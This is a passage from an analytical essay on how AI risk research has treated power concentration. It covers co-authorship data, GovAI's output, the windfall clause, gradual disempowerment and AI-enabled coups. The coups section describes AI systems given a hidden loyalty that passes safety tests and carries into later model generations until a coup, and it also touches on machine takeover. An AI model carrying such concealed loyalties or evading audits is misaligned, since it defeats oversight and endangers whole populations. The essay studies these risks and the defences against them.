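The figure may overstate how clean the divide is, because 51% of the authors in the network matched keywords from both lists by the same scoring. Roytburg and Miller also report 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, and the three percentages fit together if every author belongs to one side or the other. They therefore seem to have left out the authors who matched both lists or assigned each of them to a side.

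Their measure of distance is also less clear-cut than their headline. They counted how many pairs of authors a chain of at most five collaborations can connect:

| Pair of authors | Connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% |
| A safety researcher and an ethics researcher | 16.9% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% |

When the field labels were shuffled at random, 21.5% of mixed pairs had a short link, a higher share than with the real labels, so there is a real gap between the fields. But an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to have a short link to someone in safety than to someone else in ethics, so part of the apparent distance comes from ethics researchers having few links to each other.

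Roytburg and Miller stress that a few people connect AI safety and AI ethics research. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains between researchers in the two fields. But the figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of this dependence on a few people has little to do with the divide between the fields.

Co-authorship doesn't measure agreement, let alone politics. Bristow and colleagues found that the two communities share worries about competitive pressure and weak accountability and support many of the same policies, even though many of their members have had little contact with one another. Roytburg and Miller's data also begin in 2020 and leave out journals and technical reports, so most of the early work on AI governance isn't in them.

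The study's keyword lists make it hard to apply to research on power. Roytburg and Miller put "AI arms race" and "AI misuse" under safety but "AI governance" and "surveillance technology" under ethics, so Dafoe's agenda would count as mixed. They also put "power-seeking", which in this field usually describes a machine, under safety and "power asymmetry", which usually describes people, under ethics. A paper about a president who uses obedient machines to stay in office could match either list or neither.

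## Whether attention to power concentration lasted after 2018

In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe put robust totalitarianism first among his four catastrophes. Later research on that subject is a second test of how much the founders matter. Researchers should have drifted back to misalignment once the new groups were established if the founders' priorities lasted, whereas work on power concentration should have kept growing if the entrants changed the field.

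Neither happened cleanly. The subject faded at the Oxford centre and came back in 2025, mostly through people who worked elsewhere.

### How founders leave their mark

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe pointed out that organisations often keep the form they had when they began. Founders build with the money, skills and ideas of their time, and the form they choose can outlast those conditions. It may last because it still works best, because people who benefit from it defend it, or because no competitor forces a change.

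Later sociologists called this "imprinting". In a 2013 review, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik described a short period when an organisation is unusually open to influence, followed by a long one when it keeps the effects. James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton studied young Silicon Valley technology firms in the 1990s and found that a founder's first ideas about how to treat employees helped predict how many managers the firm had years later. Burton and Christine Beckman found a similar effect in individual jobs, which people tended to leave sooner if their background differed from the first holder's.

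Bostrom, who founded the institute that housed GovAI, and Dafoe, who founded GovAI itself, could each have influenced what its researchers studied. Bostrom's influence would pull them towards misalignment, and Dafoe's towards war and arms races. Either would count as founder influence, but only Bostrom's would support the critics, who blame the older generation's politics.

People are freer in a research field than in a firm, since anyone who dislikes an institute's interests can publish elsewhere. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied the influence of eminent scientists on their fields. They began with 12,935 eminent life scientists, 452 of whom died while still active in research. They identified the narrow subfields of those who died by finding papers on closely related topics, then compared them with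 the subfields of similar scientists who had lived.

After a leading scientist died, their former collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little evidence that the leading scientists had used their power over grants or journals to keep rivals out. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge them. But fewer newcomers arrived where the surviving collaborators held influential posts, such as journal editorships.

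A founder can therefore hold a subject back without opposing it, and his friends can continue to do so after he leaves. If AI risk research works the same way, new work on power concentration should have come from people with no ties to the founders, mostly after the founders' influence had declined. The comparison with the life sciences is loose, because they have thousands of subfields and AI risk research had only a handful of institutes.

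### The Oxford centre turns to companies

GovAI had seven core researchers in 2019 and nine in 2020. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2019*, they worked on export controls, technical standards, public opinion and the balance between attack and defence in war. GovAI's donors included the Harvard–MIT fund, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute.

Two works from 2019 were about power. In her doctoral thesis on who would govern AI, Jade Leung traced how control over aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography had shifted as each technology matured. Remco Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote an article against dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents, the two classes at the top of Karnofsky's 2016 list. They added "structural" risks, in which AI changes the situation leaders face so that even sensible, well-meaning ones make dangerous choices. This category covers race dynamics well but tyranny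 less well, because a tyrant isn't a well-meaning leader in a bad situation.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2020* summarises 17 reports and academic publications. Three are mainly about what AI companies own, earn or are allowed to do together. Nathan Calvin and Leung studied how companies use patents and other intellectual property in AI, and Cullen O'Keefe studied how national security concerns might affect decisions about monopolies. A government has a reason not to break up a company it relies on for defence. The third is the proposal for a windfall clause. A fourth paper, on what would happen if AI systems needed less data, is partly about market concentration. None of the summaries mentions dictatorship or coups.

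This is a crude count based on short summaries, but it shows a change from the 2018 agenda, in which companies were a minor subject. Two years later his group was publishing on companies but, as far as the summaries show, not on dictators. If the founders had passed on a libertarian trust in markets, research on corporate power should have been the last of these to grow.

### The windfall clause

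O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Flynn, Garfinkel, Leung and Dafoe published *The Windfall Clause* in 2020, a fuller version of the profit-sharing promise in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. An AI developer that signed would have to share its profits only if AI brought it an extremely large part of the world economy. Companies would have to sign early, while they think such profits very unlikely and give up little by promising to share them, because a company that already expected the profits would give up a lot of money.

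Here is an invented example. Suppose the world economy produces $100 trillion a year and a company has promised to give away half of any profit above 1% of that, or $1 trillion. If it earns $3 trillion, then:

profit above the threshold = 3 − 1 = $2 trillion

donation = ½ × 2 = $1 trillion

The company keeps $2 trillion and, as in Bostrom's proposal, all its control over the machines. Enforcement is also a problem, because a company that earns 3% of everything the world produces might be strong enough to ignore a contract.

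Four of the six authors, Dafoe, Flynn, Garfinkel and Leung, entered the field between 2016 and 2018, so newcomers were developing an insider's idea. GovAI credits the project with inspiring the Partnership on AI's Shared Prosperity Initiative.

Several of these people soon worked for such companies. By the end of 2020, O'Keefe was at OpenAI and Cihon was at GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Miles Brundage had joined OpenAI by 2019 while remaining an affiliate of the centre. Dafoe later went to DeepMind. Before that, in 2020, he wrote a paper with seven co-authors, six of whom worked at DeepMind, on how AI systems could learn to cooperate.

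It is plausible that people stop studying corporate power when a corporation pays them, but the researchers' moves to companies are weak evidence for this. O'Keefe's report on monopolies came out when he already worked at OpenAI, and Crawford and Whittaker had criticised the technology industry while working for Microsoft and Google. The centre did lose several of the people who had begun its work on who would profit from AI.

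### The centre's later focus on security

GovAI now says its central focus is the threats that general-purpose AI may pose to security. It also supports research on other risks, including unemployment, inequality, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions by companies, and says that solutions to many of these problems are connected. Its four main research questions cover responsible development, regulation, international coordination and access to computing power, but not totalitarianism.

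Power has become a secondary concern, which fits the founders' priorities, but the centre hasn't gone back to focusing on misalignment. "Security" covers attacks by criminals and states as well as machines that escape control. The centre's present leader, Ben Garfinkel, is also unlikely to restore the founders' views. In a 2020 interview he argued that the classic case for expecting catastrophic accidents relied on vague abstractions and toy thought experiments, although he still thought work on AI safety and governance was very valuable.

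If the centre's focus on security reflects anyone's influence, it is Dafoe's, since it is roughly what one would expect from a scholar of war. But centres write public statements partly for donors and officials, and officials are more likely to ask for advice about cyberattacks than about how to stop their own president from seizing power. The statement may also obscure individual interests, because a researcher who studies access to computing power may be concerned about monopoly.

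### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues revived the question of power in January 2025 with *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argued that humanity could permanently lose control without a coup, a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a rebellion by machines.

The paper begins by explaining why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a selfish reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

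AI could remove that reason. If machines do most jobs better and more cheaply, a company that insists on human managers will lose to one that doesn't. As wages fall, people have less to spend, so firms produce less of what people want. Governments collect their taxes from AI profits and no longer need to please voters. Rich AI companies can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to slow down.

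People might still be well off for a time. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative" disempowerment, in which people have plenty of money but less and less influence, from "absolute" disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. The economy could grow quickly throughout the first stage, so the loss of influence would not show up in the usual economic statistics.

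The argument closely resembles value erosion from competition, the last of Dafoe's four catastrophes. Kulveit and colleagues expanded a short list entry into a long account of the economy, culture and the state. Their argument isn't quite about power concentration, because the process may end with nobody in charge. They say that the existing debate often focuses on power passing to a small group of people, and ask readers to consider that it might pass to AI systems instead.

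*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and says that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They do depend on that assumption, because if AI stopped improving while firms still needed people for a third of their work, those people could still strike.

### Coups with obedient machines

Three months later, *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gave a detailed account of how a small group could seize a country. Bostrom's writing on the subject since 2005 had not included one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar all worked with Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI.

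In their simplest case, a president has a robot police force that is openly loyal to him. In the second, which is harder to detect, the head of an AI company asks the AI systems that do its research to build the next generation with a hidden loyalty to him. That generation designs the one after it and passes the loyalty on, and no other human need ever know. Years later the army buys robots from the company. They pass every safety test and obey their officers until the day of the coup.

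In the third case, a few people have AI that nobody else can use. Davidson and colleagues estimate how large such an advantage might be from the amount of computing power available:

number of AI workers = total computing power ÷ computing power needed for each worker

They expect the largest AI company to have about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers, and they think the upper end is more plausible. Even the lowest figure would give one executive a million expert strategists, hackers and weapons designers that work without rest and don't talk to journalists.

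Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the forces did not intervene, so the plotters might not need to defeat a whole army. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers, that no one person command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that independent auditors check systems for hidden loyalties. They also want AI companies to share their most powerful systems with several outside groups.

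Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid a single national AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had used their race model to argue the opposite, that teams should merge. Davidson and colleagues think merging can make matters worse because they count a tyrant's victory as a disaster.

Researchers who put misalignment first answer that anyone who builds a superintelligence to rule the world is much more likely to die with everyone else than to get what he wanted. Davidson and colleagues partly agree, writing that a coup might succeed only until the misaligned machines take over from the plotter. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the forum post that introduced their work, argues that a human coup would make a machine takeover easier, because someone who stages a coup with AI has to trust it with weapons while removing the people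 who might have controlled it. On that view, people worried about misalignment should want to prevent coups too.

In 2018 Dafoe thought domestic politics would generally matter less if AGI arrived within about ten years. Davidson and colleagues treat the collapse of a democracy as urgent because many researchers and company leaders think AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. So the same expected date can lead researchers to opposite priorities. Dafoe was thinking partly of slow trends such as unemployment and inequality, while Davidson and colleagues were thinking of a coup that might take a day. Brennan's view that beliefs about facts decide what people study therefore needs a qualification, since the effect of those beliefs also depends on which threat researchers have in mind.

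### Who brought the subject back

None of the nine people who wrote these two papers was a well-known writer on AI risk before 2016, though most weren't outsiders either. That counts against the simple story that the old insiders changed their minds.

Rose Hadshar has the clearest link to the earlier period, since Dafoe thanks her in the 2018 agenda. That doesn't show what she was working on, but she knew about governance research when it was new. Jan Kulveit had been a researcher at FHI. Tom Davidson came later. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) introduces him as someone who worked on how fast AI would advance and only more recently on coups, and Open Philanthropy had published his earlier research. He changed subjects after joining the field, as Muehlhauser had done.

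In 2023, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman wrote a paper on whether AGI could preserve one set of values or institutions indefinitely. Davidson and colleagues rely on it when they argue that the leaders of a coup could stay in power forever. Shulman, an insider, had seen the danger of permanent totalitarianism from the start, but he gave it only one sentence in 2011 and took until the 2023 paper to help examine in full how it might last.

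David Duvenaud and David Krueger had university posts in Toronto and Montreal. The other three, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and Deger Turan, worked at small research groups and a British government funding agency. The two teams knew each other's work. In *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post, Hadshar thanks Ammann, Davidson, Duvenaud and Karnofsky for help with her later writing on power.

The renewed attention to power concentration seems to differ from the pattern Azoulay and colleagues found in the life sciences. The timing fits, since both papers appeared within a year of the closure of Bostrom's institute in April 2024. But the new work came largely from people the older circle had employed, funded or talked to, whereas in the life sciences it came from people who had never worked with the star scientist.

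The influence of Dafoe's centre is also hard to find. Davidson and colleagues cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, his paper on openness, and political scientists who study military coups, but their references have no entry for Dafoe. They may have learned from his agenda without citing it. Still, if the researchers who entered the field in 2018 had permanently changed how it thinks about tyranny, later researchers would probably have built on their work.

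We can't tell from this how the nine vote. The critics' explanation works only if the newcomers had different politics, and nothing in either paper shows that its authors did. Their interest in advanced AI and permanent outcomes puts them closer to the insiders than to the founders of AI Now.

### How many people and how much money

80,000 Hours now lists extreme power concentration second among its core problems, after AI systems that seek power for themselves, and puts gradual disempowerment among its "emerging priorities".

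*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), the organisation's guide to the subject, describes three routes that could reinforce each other. A group might use AI to seize an institution, a company might become richer than the rest of the world combined, or people might lose the ability to understand what is happening in time to stop it. In a fictional example, AI advisers built by one company help persuade officials, journalists and voters that its merger with a rival is good for the country. Hadshar considers the loss of understanding the least studied of the three.

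She knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem, at a handful of organisations, and fewer who worked on it full-time. As of September 2025 she knew of one public round of grants, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. In 2026 another advocate of the subject complained that far too few people worked on it and put the number of full-time researchers at perhaps a dozen.

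| | Size |
|---|---|
| GovAI's core team, all subjects, 2020 | 9 people |
| Extreme power concentration, 2025 | "A few dozen" people, fewer full-time |
| Extreme power concentration, 2026 estimate | Perhaps 12 full-time |
| Open Philanthropy's grant to CSET, 2019 | $55 million |
| Only public grant round on power concentration known to Hadshar, 2025 | $4 million |

A dozen full-time researchers would be more than GovAI had for all its subjects in 2020, so the number working on power concentration may have grown despite the complaint. But the number of people working on AI safety has also grown greatly, and these figures don't show whether the share who work on power has risen or fallen. Funding is easier to judge. A single grant for security research in 2019 was almost 14 times as large as the only public funding round on extreme power concentration that Hadshar knew of in 2025.

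Both counts also depend on who is included. Hadshar points out that much work in governments, courts and universities already limits more ordinary concentrations of power. Neither count would include a lawyer fighting a technology monopoly or most of AI Now's staff.

Hadshar also advises most people to keep the danger in mind rather than work on it directly, at least for now. There are few jobs, and careless work could backfire by giving ambitious people ideas or making rivals race for power. Karnofsky hesitated over misuse research in 2016 because he also worried it could backfire, though he feared premature regulation rather than imitation. A subject can therefore rise in the rankings while its advocates discourage most people from working on it.

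Hadshar also takes seriously the argument for concentrated power, which is that a single AI developer would have no rival to race against and so less reason to neglect safety. She thinks it is unclear whether concentration would make the other dangers of AI better or worse overall. Dafoe faced the same conflict between the risks and benefits of concentration in 2018 and did not resolve it.

*New 80k problem profile* attributes some of the disagreement to people not having thought seriously about the subject for very long. Bostrom described the danger in 2005, so this explanation must depend on the word "seriously". Twenty years later, researchers still disagree about whether to fear a president more than the head of an AI company, and even about whether a human takeover and a machine takeover are different problems.

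An employee of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, replied that the risk of power concentration seemed at least as great as that of an AI takeover. The field had historically focused more on misalignment, and the employee wasn't sure that choice had "held up". The employee hoped that ten times as many people would be working usefully on power concentration by 2027 and invited people to apply for funding to change careers. Although the comment wasn't funding policy, its writer was openly questioning the priority that Karnofsky had set.

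### Ngo's call for political thinking

Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, made a broader criticism in a talk to effective altruists that he published in 2025. He argued that the movement had spent its early years on ideas and the next few on building organisations. He said it now influenced laws and governments, where a mistake could do enormous harm, but was still much better at thinking about the distant future than about the next 20 years of politics.

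Ngo divided people worried about AI into two camps. The first fears anarchy, in which AI lets any terrorist build a biological weapon, so it wants central control. The second fears that a few officials or companies will control AI, so it wants to spread AI widely. He thought most people in AI governance belonged to the first camp, which might explain why they paid so much attention to biological weapons. He wanted rules with strong checks and balances, so that preventing one danger wouldn't produce the other.

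Ngo leaned towards the second camp. He complained at length about the growth of regulation and had argued publicly that a Republican victory in the 2024 American election would probably be better. So distrust of government was part of what led Ngo to call for more attention to concentrated power, whereas the critics use the same distrust to explain why the founders neglected the subject.

A reader objected that Ngo had divided the two fears too neatly between the parties, since left-wing critics of technology companies also complain that a few firms hold unaccountable power. People on either side could therefore become interested in power concentration, though they would probably disagree about whether to start with the state or the companies.
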